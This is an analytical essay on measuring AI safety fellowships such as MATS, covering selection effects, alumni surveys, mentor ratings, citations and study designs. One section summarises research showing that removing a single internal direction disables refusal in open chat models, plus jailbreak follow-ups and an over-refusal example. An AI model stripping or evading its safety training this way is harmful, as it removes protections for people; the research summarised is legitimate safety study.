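Fellows are clearly not typical applicants. In winter 2023–24, 40% of those MATS accepted had a perfect score on its coding test, compared with 15% of applicants. According to the forum comment *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, the standard has also risen. A falling acceptance rate alone would not prove that fellows are getting stronger, because the additional applicants could mostly be weak.

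### Why fellows' speed does not predict anyone else's

Two hypothetical fellowships show the problem of separating a program's effect from the effect of selection. Each has 100 applicants and six places. In both, the fellows publish a first paper after 6 months, while the rejected applicants take 24 months on their own.

| | Fellows, with the program | Same fellows, without it | Rejected applicants | Effect of the program |
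|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship A | 6 months | **6 months** | 24 months | none |
| Fellowship B | 6 months | **24 months** | 24 months | 18 months saved |

Two fellowships could each report that their fellows produced alignment research in six months, 18 months sooner than rejected applicants, even if one had selected people who were already fast and the other had made ordinary applicants faster. The fellowships would differ only in what their fellows would have done without the program, which researchers call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, because the fellows did take part.

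The 18-month gap is the sum of two quantities:

effect of the program = fellows' time without it − fellows' time with it

selection effect = rejected applicants' time − fellows' time without it

At Fellowship A, selection explains the whole gap. An ordinary applicant who got a place there would still need 24 months, compared with six at Fellowship B. Real fellowships probably fall in between, and their publication records alone do not show where.

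The effect may also vary from person to person. A weekly meeting with a mentor can save months for someone who already knows how to run experiments. Someone who spends the first eight weeks learning to run them may get much less from the same meetings, or may gain more because they have more to learn. So even a perfect estimate of how much MATS helps its fellows would not be enough to predict how much it would help an average applicant.

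### What alumni said in 2024

In early and mid 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who responded (46% of those alumni), 68% had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common publication was a LessWrong post, which is much easier to publish than a conference paper.

MATS also asked how the program had contributed to their publications:

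- 78% said the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS.
- 14% said it came out one to six months sooner.
- 10% said it came out more than six months sooner.
- 8% said its quality was much higher.

MATS describes the 78% as a share of respondents, but only 68% had published anything. The figure is presumably 78% of the roughly 49 people with a publication, or about 38 people. On the same basis, only about 12 people said MATS had sped up their publication by at least a month.

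Surprisingly few people said that the program made their paper come out sooner, given that it aims at speed. In a comment on an audit of such programs, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. People who thought their paper would never have existed without the program probably saw no point in saying that it came out sooner.

The 78% is also easy to misread. It combines "possibly" with "probably", and someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that their paper depended on MATS could choose "possibly". And the question was about a particular publication, whereas ramp-up time depends on how soon a fellow would have produced any paper. Without MATS, a fellow who spent ten weeks on a mentor's idea would surely not have written that paper, but might have written a different one in the same year.

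A few alumni described downsides to MATS. One said that writing the research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took quite a bit of time away from research. Another, who had left a job as a machine-learning engineer, thought they might have become a better engineer by staying.

### How much non-response could matter

The 72 respondents imply about 157 alumni in total, so about 85 did not answer. If a share *r* of alumni respond and a share *p* of the respondents have published, the share of all alumni who have published must lie between

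*rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.46 and *p* = 0.68, the range is from 31% to 85%.

| Assumption about the alumni who did not respond | Share of all alumni who published |
|---|---|
| None had published | **31%** |
| They were half as likely to have published as respondents | 50% |
| They were just as likely | 68% |
| All had published | **85%** |

The 50% row is believable, but neither extreme is. People who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey from their old fellowship. By the same calculation, no fewer than 24% of alumni would say their publication at least possibly depended on MATS.

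These bounds account only for missing answers. Even if everyone had responded, MATS would still have had only people's guesses about how their year would have gone without the program.

### What fellows would have done otherwise

Fellows' plans before the program are better evidence, because gratitude cannot have influenced them yet. At the start of winter 2023–24, MATS asked its fellows what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS did not exist. In response, 24% said they would be doing independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they would be doing alignment research with one. Another 21% expected to work at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% expected to take classes.

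So at least a third expected to be doing alignment research anyway. MATS could make them faster or better, but it did not get them started. The people who would have stayed in a technology job might have done no research without the program. Seven of the eight fellows who would otherwise have had a mentor were students, so career switchers probably had worse alternatives than students. If so, the program affected them more than it affected the average fellow.

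In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) considers this possibly the most significant finding in MATS's report. It argues that people that motivated would probably have entered alignment research on their own, so MATS may be "measuring its selection function and reporting it as its treatment effect".

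The argument is good on whether these people would have entered the field, but weaker on how quickly they would have published. MATS also provides housing, food, an office and a mentor, and someone might well work unpaid for those because they expect to be much slower without them. The alumni also answered after the program, when they knew how valuable it had been.

### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. Among the 106 respondents whose program is known, 68 (64%) reported a publication since MATS and 35 (33%) reported a paper at a top conference. Without respondents from the eighth program, which had begun only a few months earlier, the figures rise to 77% and 40%. As in 2024, respondents were probably more successful than the average alum.

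Respondents could also say what MATS had done for them:

| What MATS provided | Respondents |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | **32** |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |

Skill ranked first among the answers, although according to the commentary below the table, connections and résumés dominate. Skill also bears most directly on ramp-up time. A stronger résumé and a reference help someone get hired or funded, which leads to more research later but does not make a first paper come sooner. Connections can do that as well as speed up a first paper, since some contacts become co-authors. In the 2024 survey, 63% of alumni had met a research collaborator through MATS.

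Fewer than a third of respondents named skill. If the rest gained little skill, selection would account for much of their success. But MATS may have asked this question only of people who had a particular job or publication in mind, and someone who learned a lot could have picked the reference because it got them the job.

### How well applications predict performance

If fellows do well mainly because MATS picks the right people, one might expect the strongest fellows to have submitted the strongest applications. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings, using R², the share of the variation in ratings that a formula based on the applications can account for. R² runs from 0 (no better than guessing the average) to 1 (perfect prediction).

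A formula with many variables will fit a small group fairly well by chance. The technical notes imply five variables for the seventh program and nine for the others, so the last column shows the average R² that the same number of variables would produce if they were unrelated to the outcome.

| Program | Fellows | R² | R² from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (winter 2025) | 57 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 67 | **0.34** | 0.14 |
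| 9 (winter 2026) | 55 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

Only the eighth program's figure is clearly better than chance. In the seventh, the applications had no detectable predictive value. In the eighth and ninth programs, human reviewers also scored applicants on research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* reports that those four scores alone gave an R² of 0.16 and 0.18, compared with about 0.05 for a count of the skills that a language model found in each résumé. Human judgment of research ability therefore seems to contain some information, though not much.

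The coding test did worse. It measured general programming, and all applicants to these three programs took the same version. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected applicant, the accepted applicant scored higher 70% to 78% of the time, partly because reviewers could see the scores. But among fellows, the scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

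Predicting publications went slightly better. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that, given one random fellow who later published and one who did not, the formula scored the one who published higher 72% to 78% of the time. These figures are unreliable because the formula was tested on the same people it was fitted to, and only 21 of them were in the eighth program. The best single predictor in the two most recent programs was the fellow's earlier publication record. This is direct but modest evidence of selection, since some of the people who published after MATS had also published before it.

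### Why weak prediction does not make selection unimportant

The coding test may still be useful for choosing among applicants, although the commentary on these analyses recommends dropping it or giving it less weight. The analyses have a problem called range restriction, because mentors rated only the people who got in. When everyone in a group has a high score, the differences between scores are small and predict little, even if the score matters a great deal across all applicants.

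In the invented example below, ten people apply and the four with the highest test scores get in. Performance is how well each applicant would do in the program if admitted.

| Applicant | Test score | Performance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | rejected |
| B | 2 | 1 | rejected |
| C | 3 | 4 | rejected |
| D | 4 | 3 | rejected |
| E | 5 | 6 | rejected |
| F | 6 | 5 | rejected |
| G | 7 | 8 | **admitted** |
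| H | 8 | 10 | **admitted** |
| I | 9 | 7 | **admitted** |
| J | 10 | 9 | **admitted** |

Selecting four of the ten people by test score gave an average performance of 8.5, compared with 5.5 for four chosen at random. The correlation between score and performance is 0.90 across all ten people but zero among the four admitted, so a program that looked only at its own fellows would wrongly conclude that the test was worthless.

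There is a standard formula for the size of this effect when a program admits people on a single score. If *r* is the correlation among all applicants, and *u* is the spread of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among everyone, then the correlation among those admitted is

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

*u* is about 0.38 for the top 6% of a normal distribution. A fairly strong correlation of 0.5 among applicants would shrink to about 0.22 among fellows, which would be hard to distinguish from zero with only about 60 fellows.

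MATS admits people on more than one score, which creates a further distortion. Suppose a mentor takes anyone whose coding and research scores add up to at least 15. Someone with 10 for coding needs only 5 for research, while someone with 6 for coding needs 9. Among those who get in, the weaker coders will tend to be the better researchers, so high coding scores may even appear to predict worse performance.

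In the eighth MATS program, fellows with higher coding scores got lower ratings from their mentors for AI safety knowledge and for commitment to the program's mission (a correlation of −0.33 in both cases). Selection may explain this. MATS probably accepted some weaker programmers because they knew a lot about AI safety.

The test also has a maximum score. In winter 2023–24, 40% of fellows reached it, so the test could not distinguish between them.

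None of this shows that the coding test is useful, because the ratings are equally consistent with a test that predicts performance well among all applicants and one that doesn't predict it at all. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that a different version of the test, used in summer 2026, added almost nothing to the main application score in predicting whom mentors would choose. To find out whether the test predicts performance, MATS would have to admit some people with low test scores and see how they do.

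Other programs have the same difficulty. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, by Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, used data on 4,659 alumni of American programs that train doctors to do research. Grades, admission test scores and similar measures did not predict how students performed in training or whether they went on to research careers, even when students in the top fifth were compared with those in the bottom fifth. The sample is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation, but everyone in it had already passed a demanding selection.

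Sometimes, though, application scores are poor predictors even when there is little range restriction. Yale EA, a student group, found that application scores for its fellowship did not predict who became involved later. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, written by one of the organizers, notes that the group had rejected hardly anyone in some rounds, so the people it admitted were almost the full range of applicants.

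### Following the people who just missed

The most practical way to separate the program's effect from selection is to compare the last people admitted with those who narrowly missed a place. The two groups should be nearly the same on average, especially if the admissions decisions were noisy. In an example of noisy judgment cited by Thomas-Walters, a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers typically changed by 1.4 points out of 10 between the first impression and a later reassessment. The two who did best were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

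MATS had 63 people on its waitlist in summer 2026. Their publications and jobs are mostly public, so a study would not need them to answer a survey. MATS would need their consent or another legal basis to use their application data this way.

The main obstacle to comparing fellows with applicants who just missed admission is sample size. Suppose 69% of fellows publish, as in MATS programs 5 to 8, but only 49% of those who just missed do. A study would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and about 360 in each to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. At 63 people per program, MATS would reach 360 after six programs, or about two years at its 2026 pace. Several fellowships could reach that number sooner by pooling their applicants. Measuring months to a first paper, and not only whether someone had published, would also provide more information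 from the same number of people.

Some applicants who narrowly missed getting in will join another fellowship or get into MATS the next time. The comparison would then show how much MATS adds over the next-best option rather than over studying alone.

Neel Nanda's summer 2025 stream provides a rough version of this comparison. Nearly all of his recent fellows publish a conference paper, while perhaps a third to two-fifths of those not selected for the final eight wrote a paper of any kind. But Nanda chose the eight largely on merit and helped the others too, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the research phase.

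### Lotteries and cutoffs

A lottery would most clearly separate the program's effect from selection. Mentors could first take the applicants they are sure about, then fill the remaining places at random from those they consider about equally good. Any later difference between the lottery's winners and losers, beyond what chance would produce, would be due to the program.

In the discussion below the audit, Kidd gave three reasons not to do this. Advanced AI may be only a few years away, so MATS should not make a cohort even slightly worse. Mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows and want the best ones. MATS's most important results also appear only 6 to 18 months after a program ends.

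Kidd's objection about mentors is the most serious, since MATS cannot run without them. The concern about quality is weaker for a lottery that covers only the last few places. If mentors cannot reliably tell the 90th applicant from the 110th, drawing lots between them lowers quality very little. A study of past applicants avoids these objections, as Thomas-Walters replied, because it does not change who gets in.

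Thomas-Walters prefers a regression discontinuity design, which uses a program's admission cutoff. Researchers plot each applicant's later success against their application score. Success should rise smoothly with the score if the program does nothing, but it will jump at the cutoff if the program helps, because only applicants above the cutoff took part.

A study of MATS could compare applicants just above and just below the point on each mentor's ranked list where the offers stopped. Each list is short, so the study would have to combine dozens of them. The earlier cutoff, which determined who went on to the mentors, would not work. In summer 2026, roughly the 600 applicants with the highest scores passed it, but MATS reports that mentors almost never chose anyone from near the bottom of that group. People just above the cutoff were therefore hardly more likely to join MATS than people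 just below it.

A cutoff is also useful only if the people selecting applicants follow it. In *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, Ginther and Heggeness (2020) studied awards from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They found that regression discontinuity does not suit many science funding systems and advise caution in using it to study federal awards. When staff can pass over a higher-scoring applicant to fund one they prefer, applicants on either side of the cutoff may differ in ways the scores do not capture. MATS mentors have a great deal of similar freedom in choosing applicants.

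All of these methods measure the program's effect on people near the admission cutoff. One commenter who has worked with the training program ML4Good objected that such programs exist mostly for their best few participants, who may have more impact than all the others combined. Thomas-Walters replied that those people are also the most likely to have succeeded anyway, and both could be right. An applicant deciding whether a fellowship is worth doing is more likely to be near the cutoff than far above it, so the effect near the cutoff is the useful one for them.

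### What studies of other programs found

*Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College* (Dale and Krueger, 2002) used data on about 14,000 American workers. It found that attending a college whose students averaged 100 points higher on the SAT was associated with about 7.6% higher earnings, after adjusting for the student's own score and family background.

Dale and Krueger then compared students who had similar acceptances and rejections but chose different colleges. They reasoned that admissions officers see things in an application that researchers do not, such as motivation, so students with the same acceptances and rejections should be alike in those respects too. Among these matched students, the earnings advantage of attending a more selective college disappeared, except for students from low-income families. The method assumes that students' choices between offers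 were unrelated to hidden differences in ability.

Someone could do the same with people who turn down a place at MATS. There seem to have been about 30 of them in winter 2026, but many may have taken a research job instead, which would make MATS look less effective than it is.

*Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2026) studied applicants on the waitlists of the most selective private colleges. Attending one of these colleges instead of an average leading public university raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50% and almost tripled their chance of working at a prestigious firm. The 2023 version found only a small effect on average earnings, which agrees with Dale and Krueger.

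They also checked that luck had decided who got off the waitlist. If one college had been picking the stronger applicants from its waitlist, other colleges should have favored the same people, and they did not. MATS could run the same check because its applicants can apply to several streams. The result on earnings also suggests that a study of MATS should measure more than the average number of papers, because a fellowship could leave that average almost unchanged and still produce more of the rare people who start a new line of research.

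Studies of research training are more relevant. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examined all applications for these grants from 1980 to 2000, including the unsuccessful ones. Receiving a grant led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. Regression discontinuity and ordinary statistical adjustment produced the same result. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) found that NIH fellowships raised the chance of a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points.

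*Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program*, a smaller study of a Harvard program for medical researchers, reports that 72% of participants later won NIH funding, compared with 58% of rejected applicants. But participants published 2.94 papers a year and rejected applicants 2.77, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rejected group was not limited to near misses, so selection should, if anything, have widened these gaps. The study also shows that following up on rejected applicants is practical. It found publication records for 361 of 378 of them (96%), whereas 46% of alumni answered MATS's 2024 survey.

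These studies suggest that selective training usually increases research output, but by much less than comparing participants with everyone else would imply. If MATS raised its fellows' rate of publishing by 20%, as the NIH grants did, a fellow who would otherwise publish once every 12 months would publish once every 10.

The effect at MATS could be much larger, particularly for career switchers. Most of the scientists the NIH turned down already had a PhD and could continue doing research elsewhere. A software engineer MATS rejects may stay a software engineer, with nobody to suggest a project or read a draft.

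### No comparable study of an alignment program

Thomas-Walters checked 17 AI safety training programs, including MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program, LASR Labs, SPAR and ARENA. None had published results for a comparison group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. No study appears to have filled this gap since.

The closest studies do not compare participants with non-participants. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp commissioned, focuses on how many new researchers the camp produces. Thomas-Walters quotes its warning that the camp attracts people already interested in the field, who may not have needed the camp. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that around 80% of fellowship alumni were still working in AI safety, but did not establish how many would have been doing so without a fellowship.

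Kidd says that Coefficient Giving, a major funder, has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without releasing the results, and that MATS is preparing a new analysis of its own. ML4Good published an impact assessment in response to the audit and plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

MATS already has most of what it would need for a first study. Thomas-Walters suggests checking where people are 18 months after the admission decision, and that much time has passed for the winter and summer 2025 programs. MATS has application records for both. It could publish its definition of success in advance, then have someone who does not know which applicants were admitted look up each applicant's first paper.

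## What counts as a real contribution

Counting newcomers' first papers gives a four-page workshop paper the same weight as a result that changes how a company protects its models. People also judge newcomers by their forum posts, peer-reviewed papers, citations, mentors' ratings, whether others use their work, and who hires them. These measures take anywhere from weeks to years to become available.

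### Posts, preprints and peer review

LessWrong posts were the most common type of publication in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, at 45%. An author can publish a post within days of a result, and readers may find a mistake the same day. A post shows that a fellow finished something and could explain it to strangers. But quality varies widely, and a count of posts leaves out useful work that people keep private, such as Jay Bailey's early result on deception.

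A preprint takes longer and usually requires more of the researchers, who have to compare their result with earlier work, rule out other explanations and describe the experiments well enough for someone else to repeat them.

Peer review adds readers who have no stake in the fellow's success, but it takes a long time. Two Anthropic fellows and six co-authors posted the owl experiment as a preprint, *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), on 22 July 2025. *Nature* published it on 15 April 2026, according to Nature Asia, nearly nine months after the preprint and 13 months after the first cohort's planned start. Nature Asia lists two remaining limitations: the traits were simple ones, such as a favorite animal, and nobody yet knows how the data carry them.

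Peer reviewers mostly judge whether a paper is sound, new and interesting to the field. A paper can meet all three criteria without affecting how safe AI systems are.

### Citations

Citations show that other researchers noticed a paper, but they accumulate so slowly that they are almost useless for comparing recent cohorts. The table combines main-phase and extension fellows from MATS's publication tracker and apparently counts unpublished fellows as zero.

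| Program | Months since it began | Fellows with a publication | Average citations per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 65% | **44** |
| 6 | 23 | 76% | 35 |
| 7 | 16 | 77% | 16 |
| 8 | 11 | 59% | 7 |
| 9 | 4 | 14% | **2** |

Fellows in the fifth program were less likely to have published than those in the seventh, but they averaged nearly three times as many citations because their papers had been available for a year longer.

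Citations are also unevenly distributed, which averages don't show. MATS reports more than 220 papers, over 19,000 citations and an h-index of 59, which means 59 papers have at least 59 citations each. The other 160 or so can have no more than 59 each, or about 9,500 in total. So roughly a quarter of the papers must account for at least half of the citations.

Researchers cite papers for many reasons, including to dispute them. A popular topic also attracts more citations than an obscure one, whatever the quality of the work.

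### Use by researchers and companies

Someone relying on a result is better evidence that it is a real contribution. One Anthropic fellow developed a method for responding quickly to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. From only a handful of examples, the method can block whole classes of similar attacks. Anthropic says it became a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections it applies to more capable models.

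Few fellows could hope to have a company adopt their methods within months, however good their work. A fellow at Anthropic works with the people who build the company's safeguards, while someone doing equally useful work elsewhere has to get their attention first. Outsiders may also not know that a method is being used, because companies do not always announce which ones they adopt.

Claims about whole research areas are harder to assess. MATS says its fellows have helped develop about a dozen research agendas, including sparse autoencoders (a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into interpretable parts) and the study of emergent misalignment. Those agendas have influenced the field, but "helped develop" could describe anyone from the person who had the idea to someone who ran a later experiment.

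### What mentors thought fellows could do

Mentors see work that never reaches a paper, and they can rate a fellow before anything is published. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked its mentors which outcomes each fellow could likely achieve within a year "if they wanted to".

| Outcome | Fellows who could achieve it | Share of the 56 evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| First-author paper at a top conference | 43 | **77%** |
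| Job offer from an AI company's safety team | 23 | 41% |
| Founding a new AI safety research organization | 9 | 16% |

These figures record mentors' judgments of what fellows could do. A fellow who could write a conference paper may instead take a job, return to a degree or work on a project that fails, so it is hard to imagine an outcome that would prove the mentor wrong. The share of fellows who have published such a paper seems to be much lower than 77%. The 2025 alumni survey's figure for top conference papers was at most 40%, even though it included papers on which the fellow was not first author.

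A forecast would be more useful. Mentors could estimate the probability that each fellow will have a first-author paper accepted by a certain date, and MATS could check the estimates later. If mentors gave ten fellows a 70% chance each and only four succeeded, MATS would have some reason to think the mentors were too optimistic.

Halfway through the same program, mentors also rated fellows out of 10. The averages were 7.4 for technical depth, 6.9 for breadth of knowledge, 7.2 for research taste and 7.0 for understanding how their work could reduce risk. Mentors also rated how strongly they believed a fellow should get support to continue, and the average was 8.1.

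Ratings are hard to compare across mentors. One MATS mentor described giving 7s and 8s to fellows they were excited about and feeling bad about giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified. Another mentor might give the same fellows 9s.

### One general impression

Since then, mentors have rated fellows on a different set of four qualities: skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the program's mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* used principal component analysis to see how closely these ratings move together. The method finds the weighted average of the four ratings that captures the most variation between fellows.

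If the four qualities were unrelated, that average would capture little more than a quarter of the variation. If they always rose and fell together, it would capture all of it. When every pair of qualities has the same correlation *r*, the share is

(1 + 3*r*) / 4.

The last column of the table uses this formula to estimate the typical correlation between two qualities.

| Program | Fellows | Share captured by one factor | Approximate correlation |
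|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95 | 62% | 0.49 |
| 7 | 76 | 60% | 0.47 |
| 8 | 106 | 66% | 0.55 |
| 9 | 93 | **69%** | 0.59 |

All four qualities contribute about equally to the factor, so it amounts to a general impression of the fellow. The commentary below the original table gives its share as 60–80%, but no program exceeds 69%. A second factor accounts for another 21% to 23%, which suggests that mentors make at least one further distinction, possibly between technical ability and interest in safety, though it can't be identified from the published table.

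The analysis attributes the overlap to a halo effect, in which a mentor who is impressed by one quality rates the others generously too. That is plausible, but good researchers may also learn about AI safety faster, in which case the overlap is real. Differences between mentors could also produce the overlap. If one mentor gives two fellows 8 for everything and another gives two fellows 6 for everything, one factor explains all the variation, even if the four fellows are equally good and the first mentor is more generous.

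MATS may already have the data to check this, because more than one mentor evaluated some fellows. It could compare one mentor's rating of a fellow's execution with another's rating of the same fellow's safety knowledge. A strong correlation could not come from a single mentor's general impression of the fellow or generous scoring.

Ratings are also poor at showing change over time. MATS staff have said in a forum discussion that mentor ratings, among other measures of technical ability, have consistently increased, but MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* describes the ratings as remarkably stable from the sixth program to the ninth, with 25% to 35% of fellows getting at least an 8. Fellows may have improved even if their ratings didn't, because mentors may compare each fellow with others they have supervised recently, so the standard for an 8 could rise as fellows get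 better.

A critic in the same discussion suggested another problem, that ratings could rise because more mentors now want machine-learning skill and little else. The MATS side largely agreed that mentors increasingly care more about carrying out research than about AI safety strategy, but saw this as a strength. A high rating therefore depends partly on what the mentor was looking for.

### Research taste

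Research taste probably best distinguishes an independent researcher from a good assistant. On the scale MATS used in winter 2023–24, a 3 meant that a fellow was often unsure when to abandon a research direction, and a 5 that they could tell when they were stuck but might not find a better direction. An 8 meant that they could usually find and pursue good directions alone, and a 10 that they could lead a team. Mentors' ratings averaged 7.2, just below the level for independent work. Fellows rated their own taste 1.35 points higher at the end of the program than at the start.

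An increase of that size in ten weeks would be impressive if it were real, but ten weeks is rarely long enough to find out whether a choice of project was good. Neel Nanda says taste takes so long to develop because this feedback is poor. Using taste takes very little time. He sees his main role as letting fellows rely on his taste while they develop their own, by helping them choose a problem, design a clean experiment or give up on a dead end.

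Newcomers can write good papers within months largely because they rely on their mentors' research taste. A mentor who spots a hopeless direction in a weekly meeting may save a fellow six weeks. The fellow's next project could be much slower without that mentor.

MATS has tried to test research taste directly by having 393 applicants to some of its summer 2026 streams evaluate an imaginary research direction involving nanobots. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compared their results with mentors' choices.

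| Result | Applicants | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | **47%** |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI tools | 24 | 12% |

In a random pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked one had the higher test score about 63% of the time. The main application score distinguished ranked from unranked applicants equally well among the same people, although the two scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03). So the test probably measures something that the application does not. But the streams had chosen to use the test, and the mentors could presumably see the results, so part of the pattern may just be mentors acting on the scores.

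The applicants flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64 points, the same as the top group. A written test therefore does not reliably distinguish a person's research taste from a language model's. None of the applicants had completed the program at the time of the analysis, so nobody yet knew whether high scorers would choose better projects.

### Who did what on the refusal paper

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) shows why credit is hard to divide. The researchers compared models' average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. In each of 13 openly available chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, they found a single direction in that activity that controlled refusal. Suppressing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request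 for the health benefits of yoga, which one model declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso began the project at SPAR, where Nina Panickssery mentored them. Arditi and Aaquib Syed continued it at MATS under Nanda. The paper describes each person's part in unusual detail:

| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Proposing to look for a refusal direction | **Panickssery** (SPAR mentor) |
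| Early experiments on adding a direction | Obeso |
| Discovering that removing one direction stops refusal | **Arditi** |
| Building and running the experiments in the paper | Arditi and Obeso |
| Early tests of different interventions | Syed |
| Checks on the altered models, and help with writing | Daniel Paleka |
| Advice on methods and framing | Wes Gurnee |
| Main supervision | Nanda (MATS mentor) |

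Arditi also led the project and the writing. He clearly did much more than carry out instructions, even though the original question came from his mentor. Panickssery's own earlier method had changed refusals in multiple-choice tests but not in longer answers, so her suggestion might not have worked. Both the idea and the discovery were real contributions, but a count of first-author papers would credit only the discovery.

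Most papers give less information. Alex Cloud and Minh Le, the two fellows on the subliminal learning paper, contributed equally and chose the order of their names at random. Anthropic lists Samuel Marks and Owain Evans among their mentors. None of this shows who first thought of testing whether numbers could transmit a preference for owls. It could have been several people, and they might not agree afterwards on who it was.

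A contribution statement that separately listed who chose the question and who made the main decisions would help. Employers could also ask a fellow why the team dropped its second-best idea, since someone who only ran the experiments may have trouble answering.

### What happened to the refusal paper afterwards

The refusal project's first public output was a 2023 forum post about early experiments on one model, Llama 2. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and the preprint appeared in June 2024, so the project took between 5 and 11 months to reach a preprint. NeurIPS accepted the paper later in 2024. By then it had passed most of the tests that a program would normally report, but there had been little time to learn whether the finding would last.

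Researchers were still using it more than two years later. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) followed the original approach to find refusal directions in two newer models and checked that they behaved as expected. Nanda says the original work also inspired projects at several leading AI companies, including a paper from Meta on fixing the weakness.

Others found that the title was an overstatement. *Minionese* (2026) describes two studies from 2025. One found families of directions that can control refusal, and the other separated a model's recognition that a request is harmful from its decision to refuse. A jailbreak can therefore stop a model from refusing a request that it still recognizes as harmful.

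*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals of unclear requests. Each kind had its own direction, and similar kinds had similar directions. But steering a model along any of them had much the same effect, apparently because the different kinds share a core. The practical finding held up better than the claim that there is only one direction.

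In their paper, Arditi and colleagues called the work more of an existence proof than a careful study of how to find the direction, and they said the direction's meaning remained unclear. Later corrections don't make the work a failure, because its claim was specific enough for other people to test, and testing it taught them more about refusal.

A citation count would not distinguish researchers who used the method from those who corrected it or mentioned it in passing. It also would not show whether the paper made AI safer. The finding exposed how fragile safety training is in openly available models, but also made that training slightly easier to remove. The paper acknowledges this and concludes that it does not substantially change the risk of releasing such models.

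### Being hired

Anthropic says that over 40% of its first cohort joined the company full time. That would be at least five people if the cohort had 10 fellows and at least seven if it had 15, the planned range. More recently, Anthropic gave a figure of over 35% for past cohorts, but the first cohort was so small that the drop means little.

A job offer is a serious judgment of a fellow's work. Anthropic's staff had worked with the fellows for months, which gave them far better evidence than an interview provides, and they were willing to pay them to continue. Offers are also known soon after the program ends, long before citation counts become informative.

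Anthropic chose the fellows, supplied the projects and did the hiring. Its advertisement listed interest in a full-time role at the company as one sign of a good fit, though it didn't guarantee offers. The fellowship therefore works partly as a long job trial. A 35% hiring rate shows that the fellowship finds people Anthropic wants to hire, but it doesn't measure how much they learned there, and it would also depend on how many vacancies the company had.

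The rate is also an unfair measure of the fellows who did not join. Some may have turned down an offer, started a PhD or preferred to work where they could criticize the company freely. Anthropic says it has helped many more fellows move into full-time safety work at other organizations, but it gives no number. Figures for both offers and acceptances would help.

MATS does not hire most of its own fellows, so its figure of 75% of alumni working in AI alignment, transparency and security is more independent in that respect. But the figure covers a wide range of jobs, and someone can work in a field without contributing to it. One commenter on MATS's winter 2023–24 report argued that the program's design favored technical researchers who wanted to join the companies building the largest models. If so, a high placement rate at those companies would partly reflect whom MATS admitted and what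 it encouraged them to do.

### Does publishable work reduce risk?

Programs want fellows to reduce the risk from AI, but they mostly count papers, and a fellow can publish papers without reducing that risk much. A fellow who needs a job has good reason to choose a fashionable topic that will produce a result within three months, even if a slower project matters more. At the end of winter 2023–24, over 60% of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to their career, making it the most common obstacle they named.

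One MATS mentor thought that most projects at a recent poster session were fairly shallow, but accepted that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months. In this mentor's view, "legible projects" help fellows' careers most, even when mentors would rather they spent the time thinking. The mentor once spent a three-month internship mostly thinking about AI safety, which produced only a few blog posts but probably led to deeper work later. For a recent cohort, the mentor chose fellows who would be comfortable doing the same.

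A fellow like that would do badly on nearly every measure discussed here. So would one who spends the program trying several research directions and dropping them, which some MATS mentors encourage as a way to develop research taste.

The case for publishing is that vague ideas can be wrong for years without anyone noticing. MATS has defended its many experimental projects by arguing that research that frequently "touches reality" often offers the best chance of reducing risk. Outside reviewers also have less reason than a mentor to be kind. The refusal paper was useful to its critics because they could run the experiments themselves and find what was missing.

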